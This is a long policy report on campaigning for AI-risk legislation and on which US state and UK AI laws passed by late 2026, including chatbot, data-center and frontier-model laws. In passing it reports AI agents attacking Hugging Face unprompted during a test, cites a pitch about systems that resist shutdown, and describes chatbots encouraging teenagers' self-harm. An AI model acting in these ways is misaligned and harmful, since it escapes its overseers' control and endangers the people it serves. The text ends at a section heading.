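*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* found that about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. This evaluation should not count as independent, because its co-author lgonza is a member of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found, and because much of the data came from ControlAI. The evaluators disclose all of this and conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding.

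The 48.5% rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting. MPs who make time for a group called ControlAI are probably more curious about the subject than those who ignore its email, so the group could not expect to win over half of Parliament by briefing everyone. The rate also excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. If it applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings held by May 2026, about 78 of the 125 signatures would have come from those meetings. The rest would have come from people who signed without being persuaded in a briefing, perhaps because a colleague had already signed.

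Signing did not require much commitment, though the evaluators rate it as a high-commitment request. The text uses the word "extinction" only when reporting what others have said. The policy request names no bill and asks the government to do something it had already promised, so government MPs could sign without rebelling and opposition MPs could sign to embarrass ministers. Almost half of the 93 signatories in the national Parliament sit in the House of Lords, whose members never face voters. The signatories in the Commons are only about 7% of MPs.

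The statement also gives people more than one reason to sign. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says its supporters recognize superintelligence as a national security threat. Some of them may have signed because of the sentence about national security and tolerated the one about extinction. The campaign refutes the staffers' prediction about the word "extinction", but it does not show that 125 politicians think extinction is likely.

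Some supporters took more demanding steps. In January 2026, the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored NC12, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

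On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. A week later, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it.

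| Step | Support | What it asked of a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Signing ControlAI's statement | 125 by May 2026, including 93 in the national Parliament | General support for binding regulation |
| Asking the prime minister to support a ban | More than 70 MPs and peers, September 2026 | Support for a specific and drastic policy |
| Sponsoring the shutdown amendment | 11 MPs, March 2026 | Support for the wording of a law |

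The 70 are the most impressive of these figures because they asked their government to do something it did not want to do. They did so after the Hugging Face incident, which made some lawmakers more aware of the danger, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, so it is difficult to tell how much of their support came from the briefings. Other campaigners were active too. PauseAI UK (2026) says it helped organize a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025 and coordinated a letter that over 60 politicians signed.

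None of this has produced a law. The government rejected both the emergency shutdown power and the ban on superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives November 13 as the date for the next debate on Sobel's bill but predicts little progress after that. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support, because the government controls most of Parliament's time.

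The government's position may have shifted slightly. In December 2025 it said existing rules were sufficient. By October 2026 it was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). But in between, the country had changed prime ministers and AI agents had attacked real companies, so any shift can't be credited to ControlAI alone.

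The evaluators compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, a small group seeking support for a climate and nature bill, won over 246 members of Parliament in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, with about three people working on Parliament and a much less familiar subject, though Zero Hour was asking MPs to support a particular bill. ControlAI compares less well with Friends of the Earth's 2005 climate campaign. Within 18 months of that campaign's start, the government had promised a climate bill, and a law was passed after about three and a half years. But Friends of the Earth had a far larger staff, a coalition of more than 100 organizations, and 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

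ControlAI has also had little contact with ministers, who decide what becomes law. The evaluators found that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers heard far more from the industry than from its critics, though they have good reasons to meet companies.

A randomized trial would show how much ControlAI's briefings achieve. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 state legislators on four bills each, chosen at random from a set of 16, so that he could compare each legislator's positions on those bills with their positions on the others. ControlAI could similarly list 200 politicians it has never contacted and invite a random half to a briefing now and the rest six months later. It would then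 compare how many in each half signed letters, asked questions in Parliament or sponsored amendments, counting everyone it invited, including those who declined.

### Meetings with congressional staff

Accounts from Washington describe offices that know little about AI. García Martínez quotes the blogger Mass_Driver, who thinks AI governance has too few advocates. In late 2024, at least five congressional offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A member of the House did not know that people can't simply read how a language model works, and the director of a local office asked for materials explaining what a data center is.

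Many officials outside Congress also feel poorly informed about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected city, town and county officials in spring 2022 and about 500 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they were. A clear explanation may therefore help many of them more than a persuasive speech.

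The same surveys suggest that events can change more minds than briefings. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and the share of officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI to have bad effects up to the year 2100 also rose, from 35% to 55%. The surveys don't show that ChatGPT caused these changes, but no lobbying campaign reached nearly as many local officials in a year.

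An advocate who held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 took a different approach from ControlAI's, being open about loss of control and superintelligence but usually mentioning them as part of a longer list of threats that included deliberate misuse. Staffers often asked for draft legislation, since they would rather react to a short text than work out a solution themselves. The advocate thought the meetings' main effect was to move AI up the offices' lists of priorities, where it competed with perhaps a hundred other subjects.

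Even this may be optimistic. Someone else with experience in Washington replied that many staffers get their jobs partly because they are good at pretending to listen. A friendly meeting is therefore weak evidence of persuasion, while a signature is at least something other people can check.

The British and American accounts are hard to compare because ControlAI mostly met politicians and asked them to lend their names, while the American advocate met staff and made no similar request. ControlAI now also works in Washington, where it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time position. It is too early to judge the results. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in a similar period, and Parliament held several hearings on the risks of superintelligence.

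### The same argument for different offices

García Martínez opposes changing the message to suit a party, because politicians talk to each other and would notice the dishonesty. Campaigners can still choose which true argument to make first, and ControlAI's allies often start with national security. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published by PoliticsHome, Sobel mentions extinction but mainly presents superintelligence as a hostile power, dangerous to whichever country builds it. In Parliament, Sobel said that Britain had to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU, and could not be "truly sovereign" if it allowed such a threat.

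Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, calls for major investment in British AI, so that the country relies less on American and Chinese models, and for guardrails on superintelligence (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). These two arguments don't fit together easily. A government could do both, but a minister who wanted only the investment could fund more AI research and claim to have listened to her.

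In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues to Americans that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten "the security of America, of every American". The proposed ban would still allow other AI work for defense and competitiveness. On China, Miotti argues that America should seek agreements with other countries and deter anyone from building superintelligence. ControlAI has shared a draft bill for the ban with both parties' offices in Congress.

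Child safety has served more as a way to get legislators interested in AI. García Martínez found that sexualized deepfakes led some British politicians to doubt that existing laws were adequate and to want to know more about AI. Those doubts could easily lead them to ask what else the law fails to cover.

To see what a change of frame does, take a proposal that companies must be able to shut down their AI systems and that the government can order them to do so in an emergency. An advocate might introduce it in these ways:

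| Office | Opening of the pitch |
|---|---|
| A legislator already worried about extinction | "If a future system resists being turned off, we may not get a second chance. Companies should have to prove that they can do it." |
| A member of a defense committee | "In July, AI agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to. If the next target is a power grid, someone needs the authority to stop them." |
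| A legislator focused on China | "A Chinese company could lose control of its AI too, and the damage wouldn't stay in China. We can't ask Beijing for a shutdown rule if we don't have one." |
| A legislator who works on child safety | "If a chatbot starts encouraging children to hurt themselves, the company should have to switch it off that day." |

All four legislators might support the proposal but disagree about its details. A rule for chatbots that children use would satisfy the fourth legislator, but it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. The defense committee might want to keep the results of shutdown tests secret, while people worried about extinction would probably want outside scientists to check them. The argument about China is the riskiest, because a legislator could accept that Chinese AI is dangerous and conclude that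 America should build superintelligence first. An advocate who uses several frames therefore needs to find out early which systems each supporter expects the law to cover.

It is unclear which of these pitches works best. The 2021 experiment found no difference between economic and ethical frames, but it did not test pitches about extinction, loss of control or child safety, and the political situation has changed a great deal since.

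### When the public gets legislators' attention

Legislators also learn about AI from the public. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million #AI tweets with tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. In weeks when the public tweeted about AI one standard deviation more than normal, members of Congress tweeted about it 22% more. Congress had almost no influence on how much the public tweeted about AI.

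The link was strongest for economics. When the public tweeted more about innovation and growth, Congress tweeted 20% more about them. The increase was 13% for ethical issues, which could have been due to chance, and only 4% for international competition.

These effects are smaller than the percentages suggest. Members of Congress posted fewer than seven tweets a week about AI between them, so a 22% increase was about one and a half extra tweets. With so few tweets on each subject, Schiff could easily have missed a real effect on ethics. People who tweeted with #AI were also probably more interested in technology than most voters. A news event could have prompted both groups to tweet, and Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of cause and effect.

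Congress did become more interested in ethics during this period, but apparently not because of the public. Ethical issues went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while they made up less than a tenth of the public's. But Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that broad ethical statements about AI in American policymaking often did not lead to specific measures.

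The backlash against data centers in 2026 fits the idea that economic concerns persuade legislators more easily. Politicians reacted quickly to anger about power bills, a cost voters could see for themselves. This suggests that campaigners may need much stronger, or more personal, public pressure on catastrophic risk to have the same effect.

Form emails seem to put only weak pressure on legislators. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and the evaluators estimate that these directly produced between five and ten signatures. García Martínez thinks the emails also made politicians more willing to meet.

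### How AI becomes a partisan issue

Early state laws on AI often had support from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies why, using a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 and debate records from three states. It identifies four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area the issue gets attached to.

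| State and year | What the law did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to get consent before AI reviewed video interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Required some employers using AI to report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans opposed |
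| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test for discrimination | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new facial recognition purchases by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho law shows how redefining the problem can save a bill. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias existed or called the problem theoretical, and the bill narrowly passed its first committee. Its Republican sponsor then argued that, whatever people thought about bias, the public should be able to see how the software worked. The amended bill dropped the requirement to prove fairness, and nobody voted against it.

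Idaho's bill also had an unexpected ally in the trade association for bail insurance companies, which helped draft it. Risk assessment software threatens these companies because it helps courts release defendants without bail. Republicans who might have resisted regulation of business were hearing from an industry that wanted this bill. In Colorado in 2022, academics were the largest group of witnesses, and all six supported the restrictions on facial recognition.

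Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of this agreement was shallow. Republicans may have accepted a weak rule to avoid a stronger one, while Democrats may have accepted it as a first step. In their survey, 73% of legislators called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Only 129 legislators answered, about 2% of those invited, so the exact figures are unreliable. The cases also include only laws that passed, so they leave out any bills that failed because of partisanship.

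By this account, catastrophic risk has some advantages as a political issue. Democrats and Republicans haven't held party positions on it for decades, as they have on racial justice and policing. The best-known people warning about it include academics, and legislators in both parties said they would consult academics on specific questions about AI's ethics or security. In July 2026, Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down increasingly autonomous AI.

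The parties are more likely to divide over the remedies for AI risk than over the danger itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing other advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative website RedState, attacked the plan as a socialist scheme for government control and compared fear of AI to fear of global warming. It also objected to the bill's call for a worldwide ban and to ControlAI's role in it. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, the piece was attaching AI to a policy area where its readers had already taken sides.

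CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators take cues from national politicians as well as from local constituents, especially the most politically engaged partisans. Trump's "hoax" post gave Republican legislators a reason to keep quiet about extinction, although some still support testing or shutdown rules. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans were 31 points less likely than Democrats to want the government to build its own AI capacity and expertise. A Republican who accepts the danger might therefore vote to make companies test their models but oppose creating a new agency to check the results.

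## Which kinds of AI law pass?

Most AI laws that American states pass are narrow and address a familiar harm, such as a chatbot that talks to a child about suicide, a sexual deepfake, or a data center that raises its neighbors' power bills. Broad rules rarely pass, including those meant to prevent a catastrophe. Broad rules against discrimination by AI have also done badly, even though that harm is already happening, so legislators are not simply choosing present dangers over future ones.

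### The count for 2026

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026, New York University's Center on Technology Policy) lists 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws that states had enacted by July 1, compared with 121 and 27 by the same date in 2025. The number of states with a new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29.

| Subject | New state laws by July 1, 2026 | Main frame | Who acted |
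|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 28 | Power bills, water and local control | Both parties |
| Companion chatbots | 14 | Children's safety | Six Democratic and eight Republican states |
| AI in health insurance | At least 6 | Consumer protection | Both parties |
| Frontier models | One bill through the legislature (Illinois) and one narrow provision (Connecticut) | Catastrophic risk | Democratic states |
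| Broad rules on discrimination | Colorado cut back its 2024 law | Fairness | A Democratic state |

(A Democratic or Republican state here is one where that party holds the governorship and controls the legislature.) Chatbots were the most active subject of the year, but only about one in eight of the 109 laws dealt with them. The rest covered many subjects, including professional licensing, pricing algorithms and fake intimate images.

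Some of the most important laws came later in 2026. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) describes 13 AI laws that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed in the autumn, many of them about the workplace. Newsom also signed a stricter chatbot law, and New York passed one in October. These laws bring the 2026 total to more than 120. To match the 159 AI laws of 2025, states would have needed to pass 50 in the second half of 2026, compared with the 38 they passed in the second half of 2025.

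Totals like these depend on who is counting. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, found 144 AI laws in 2025, up from 99 in 2024 (*How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*). The totals also overstate how much states regulate AI companies. MultiState judged that 81% of the 136 laws it had found by November 2025 placed no duties on private companies that build or use AI (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Almost half of the 136 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or share them. Only four placed broad duties on developers.

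### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is an AI system that responds like a person and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose death made national news in 2025, had confided in ChatGPT, which offered to help write a suicide note. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found at least 75 lawsuits alleging that chatbots caused harm, many involving children.

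These cases influenced legislators directly. According to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, Raine's death made the issue feel especially close to home for State Senator Padilla, who wrote California's first chatbot law. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) reported that Washington State's push for a chatbot law followed families' lawsuits against OpenAI.

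California and New York passed the first two laws in 2025. Both were fairly light, and both states went much further a year later.

| Law | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Tell users they are talking to AI; have a procedure for users who mention self-harm |
| California, 2025 (SB 243) | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human; have a suicide-prevention procedure; remind minors every three hours to take a break; take steps against sexual content for minors |
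| California, September 2026 (SB 1119) | Check ages or protect every user as if they were a child; assess risks to children before release; limit children to one hour at a time and two hours a day by default; pass an independent audit |
| New York, October 2026 | Block a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, such as claims to be human, flattery and encouragement of secrecy |

The 2026 California law is called Adam's Law, evidently after Raine. Only a parent can relax the law's default limits for a child, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Intentional violations can cost a company up to $15,000 per affected child. In New York, the attorney general can sue for damages or to have a chatbot shut down.

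In between, chatbot laws spread to states run by both parties. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the laws share four themes: telling users they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises such as suicidal messages, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Nine of the 12 laws take effect only in 2027, so there is little evidence yet of whether they protect anyone.

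The balance between the parties depends on which laws are counted. Of the ten states on that list that acted in 2026, six were Democratic and four were Republican. Brennen's count of eight Republican states also includes "similar laws". Republican bills were more likely than Democratic ones to include strict age checks and parental oversight.

### Who wrote the chatbot bills?

Many of the 2026 bills shared the same text. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but differed in ways that helped companies. Five exempted chatbots that are part of another service, and this exemption could cover products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited who could sue, and some applied the rules for children only when a company knew, or was reasonably certain, that the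 user was a minor.

Google supported three of these bills and proposed changes to the text of Hawaii's. A Republican legislator in Colorado told NPR that a Google lobbyist had been "shopping" the bill there and had asked the legislator to sponsor it. An industry group whose members include Google said it had seen no model bill, only a company that was consistent about what it wanted. By September, all of the six states except Arizona had a chatbot law, although Nebraska's came from a different bill.

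Colorado's law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including customer service tools, products mainly for developers or researchers, and chatbots inside search engines. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all claim an exemption. A court seems very unlikely to accept that ChatGPT is mainly a product for researchers, but Gemini's connection to Google Search is a more plausible defense. Sean Camacho, a Democrat who sponsored the bill, defended the exemptions. The bill was meant to stop chatbots from grooming children or talking them into self-harm, and he did not want it to cover an insurer's chatbot or one that helps people fix their cars.

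Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother, had asked legislators for a chatbot law after her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died by suicide. Chatbots had drawn Juliana into sexual conversations. Montoya told NPR that Camacho's office had promised to consult her, then introduced the bill without doing so. She thought the bill was full of "get-out-of-jail-free cards". Her daughter's story helped bring the issue to legislators' attention, but the industry had far more influence over the bill's wording.

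### Data centers

For about 15 years, state laws on data centers did little except offer them tax breaks. Brennen found that this began to change in 2025 and that in 2026, for the first time, both Republican and Democratic states put new restrictions or duties on them. The number of laws barely rose, from 27 to 28 by midyear, so the backlash against data centers is visible in the content of the laws rather than their number.

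Oklahoma's law, for example, requires utilities to charge data centers rates that cover the cost of serving them, including costs that a utility might not recover if the data center later closed or cut its power use. Otherwise, households could have to pay for power lines that a company no longer needs. Alabama set up a state review of contracts with very large power users, Idaho limited which water sources data centers can use for cooling, and Washington and Maine took away some tax breaks.

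Many local voters went further than legislators and passed outright bans in some towns. The Maine and New York legislatures each passed a statewide moratorium. The governor vetoed the one in Maine, and New York's governor had not yet decided as of July.

### Colorado's retreat on discrimination

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by software that helps decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The law placed duties on companies that use such systems as well as those that build them. In 2025, legislators failed to agree on a compromise and postponed the law until June 2026. They then cut it back heavily before it took effect.

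None of the similar bills that MultiState tracked in other states in 2025 became law. Virginia's came closest, but the state's Republican governor vetoed it. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

Colorado was an unlikely place for this to happen. CAID (2026), which tracks state AI bills, counts more than 108 bills there since 2021, and thirteen core laws. Democrats govern the state, and they have long been concerned about discrimination.

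The main weakness of Colorado's original law was probably its breadth. It would have affected employers, banks, landlords and insurers across the state, all of whom had a reason to complain, while a chatbot law affects a few dozen companies at most. Narrower rules on related problems have passed. At least six states, including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington, restricted health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026. In the autumn, California required developers of AI tools for medical decisions to reduce known or predictable bias.

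Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI* that state legislators had moved from sweeping frameworks to narrower laws that relied on transparency. In *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, Zweifel-Keegan saw the same preference for narrow bills in 2026, with separate ones on chatbots, health care and pricing.

### What federal documents cover in detail

At the federal level, weapons and cyberattacks get more attention than jobs or the environment. The evidence comes from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that the archive includes only documents that directly address AI. It therefore excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include official guidance on applying the act to AI.

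Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have classified more than 1,000 documents from this archive by the risks they cover. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the 684 that came from federal authorities between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. Each document has a coverage score for each of 24 risks:

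- **1:** The document does not mention the risk.
- **2:** It mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures against it.
- **3:** It sets out clear measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

For example, a bill that mentioned in passing that AI could help terrorists make weapons would score 2 for that risk. If it also specified how an agency should test models for this ability and what to do with the results, it would score 3.

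Hung and colleagues then counted the documents that mention each risk (a score of 2 or 3) and calculated the share of those that treat it in detail (a score of 3), which they call depth. Thirty-eight documents, or 6% of the total, mention the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, which is close to what this report calls loss of control. Ten of those treat it in detail, so its depth is 26%.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed treatment | Depth |
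|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 19% |

(An appendix to the paper swaps the definitions of weapons and fraud, so the weapons row may really belong to fraud. In that case the figures for weapons would be 62 of 160, or 39%.)

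Toxic content, AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm each appear in 38 documents. Seventeen documents include detailed measures against toxic content, such as child sexual abuse images and encouragement to do harm, but only two include them against environmental harm. The number with detailed measures against AI pursuing its own goals falls between these. It is slightly higher than the number for inequality and worse jobs, although voters worry much more about jobs than about this risk.

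One reason may be that federal documents are mostly about the government's own work. National security appears in 415 of the 684 documents, and other public administration in 392. Federal defense and intelligence agencies are responsible for threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, while states regulate power companies, insurers and much of consumer protection. This division of work could explain part of the difference between federal and state priorities, even if federal and state legislators fear the same things.

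These figures measure how much attention the documents give each risk, not how much the law regulates it. The 684 documents include bills that never passed, and a minor bill counts as much as a presidential order. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the scores after researchers had compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. The documents also predate most of the 2026 backlash against data centers. A risk with a low score may still be regulated, since older labor or environmental laws may apply to AI without mentioning it.

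### Why do these laws pass?

Public concern better explains which subjects legislators take up than which bills become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, but chatbot bills were not much more likely to pass than other AI bills. By July, states had enacted at most 14% of the chatbot bills that Brennen counted, compared with 12% of all AI bills in MultiState's final figures for 2025.

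Jobs are a harder case for this explanation. People rate job losses among their greatest worries about AI, yet few laws try to prevent them. California's new laws require employers to give detailed notice when AI leads to layoffs and to involve a human in decisions to fire people, but they don't stop a company from replacing its staff with AI. No rule that would save an accountant's job is as simple as requiring a chatbot company to send suicidal users to a crisis line.

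Identifiable victims made it easier to pass chatbot laws. Raine's and Setzer's grieving parents could speak to legislators, and the families' lawsuits kept the subject in the news. Deepfakes, the most common subject of state AI laws in 2025, also have identifiable victims. But algorithmic discrimination has clear victims too, such as Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. People who lose a job or a loan because of an algorithm are harder to find, because they often don't know that software was involved.

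Advocates of laws on catastrophic AI risk can't point to people it has killed, but the Hugging Face incident may have played a similar role. Newsom cited the attack in his order for California officials to speed up two new laws on independent audits of AI companies.

Low cost to industry is a strong explanation for the first chatbot laws. In 2025, Governor Newsom had two bills to protect children from chatbots, and he signed the one that would cost companies less. That bill, SB 243, had become considerably narrower in the legislature and had lost support from at least one group as a result, according to the magazine Governing. Newsom vetoed the other, AB 1064, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the chatbot could not foreseeably harm them in certain ways. Some companies also had less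 to lose from the laws that other states passed in 2026. By early that year, Character.AI and Meta had banned minors from their AI chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

The later laws in California and New York don't fit this explanation. AFP's *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) describes a backlash from AI companies, and a technology group in the state complained of "vague language". New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the law anyway, less than a week before she stood for election. By then eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to children and deception of adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. When a subject is this prominent, opposing the industry may be politically safer for a governor than siding with it.

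Ready-made text helps a law spread quickly and explains why so many chatbot laws look alike, but it doesn't explain why laws on some subjects pass more often than others. States could also copy the frontier-model laws that California and New York passed in 2025. A handful introduced similar bills in 2026, but by July only the Illinois legislature had passed one. For chatbots, states could choose between text from industry lobbyists and a stricter model, Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, which more than 70 organizations endorsed.

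### Trump's order

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. It said a future federal law should leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data centers, which became two of the most active areas of AI legislation in 2026.

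The order could not cancel any state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that, as JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* points out. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 earlier in 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Legislators might still have avoided subjects that could bring a lawsuit or cost their state money.

There is some evidence that they did. Ten fewer states had passed an AI law by July than a year earlier, and Brennen thinks the order may have steered states toward the subjects it left to them. In March 2026, the White House proposed a national framework that would again leave child protection and data center siting to the states, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). The administration was openly hostile to other state laws. It defended the framework by attacking "woke" laws such as Colorado's on discrimination and New York's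 RAISE Act on frontier models, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026). Bills on both subjects did badly in 2026.

Other evidence suggests that the risk of losing money did not deter states. If it had, those with the most broadband funding should have been the most cautious, but the evidence for this depends on California, which had not yet acted by July. States that had passed an AI law by then had an average of $742 million at stake, compared with $921 million for the rest. Counting California among the states that passed laws raises their average to $874 million and lowers the average for the rest to $780 million. Republican states had more reason to listen to Trump, but they were only slightly less likely to have passed an AI law (61%, compared with 69% of Democratic states).

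The timing is also a problem for this explanation. California and New York passed their first chatbot laws before the order, and Colorado had already postponed its discrimination law. States also kept passing laws on subjects outside the two exemptions, such as health insurance. The order probably gave legislators another reason to choose child safety and data centers, which they were already moving toward. Trump may have exempted those subjects because attacking them would have been unpopular, in which case the exemptions partly result from public concern.

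## What survives when a catastrophic-risk proposal becomes law?

Transparency requirements survive best. California and New York have passed laws that make developers of frontier models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law lets the state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, requires a license to build a frontier model, or provides for a pause in development. Legislators removed requirements for outside audits from both laws before they were final.

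### What the 2023 papers asked for

Three documents from 2023 contain most of the original proposals. The Future of Life Institute followed its open letter with *Policymaking in the Pause*, which recommended outside audits, liability for harm, and controls on access to large amounts of computing power. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny of models, and discussed licenses for frontier developers. That autumn, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for incident reports and whistleblower protection in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable future systems and to pause their development if worrying abilities appeared. Legislators soon took up another idea, that companies must be able to shut their models down.

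The table compares these proposals with two California bills (SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53), New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026, the European Union's AI Act, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026. The EU column covers only the rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for frontier models.

| Proposal | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
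|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License for developers | No | No | No | No | No |
| Testing before release | Yes, and no release at unreasonable risk | Companies summarize their own assessments | As in SB 53 | Yes | Companies summarize their own assessments |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | No | No | No, but the European Commission can evaluate models | Yearly |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay | Yes |
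| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Existing EU rules apply | No |
| Liability or fines | State could sue over harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to do it | No | No | Commission can have a model withdrawn | Government could suspend a model in an emergency |
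| General pause | No | No | No | No | No |

Only some of these measures are in force, and several other states have considered bills of their own.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed on September 29, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Signed on September 29, 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
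| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Signed in 2026; a broad AI law with whistleblower protection for frontier developers' staff |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in the state senate in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, while one sponsor rewrites it |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, lists Illinois's bill and the California and New York laws as "closely related" laws on frontier safety.

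### SB 1047 and the veto

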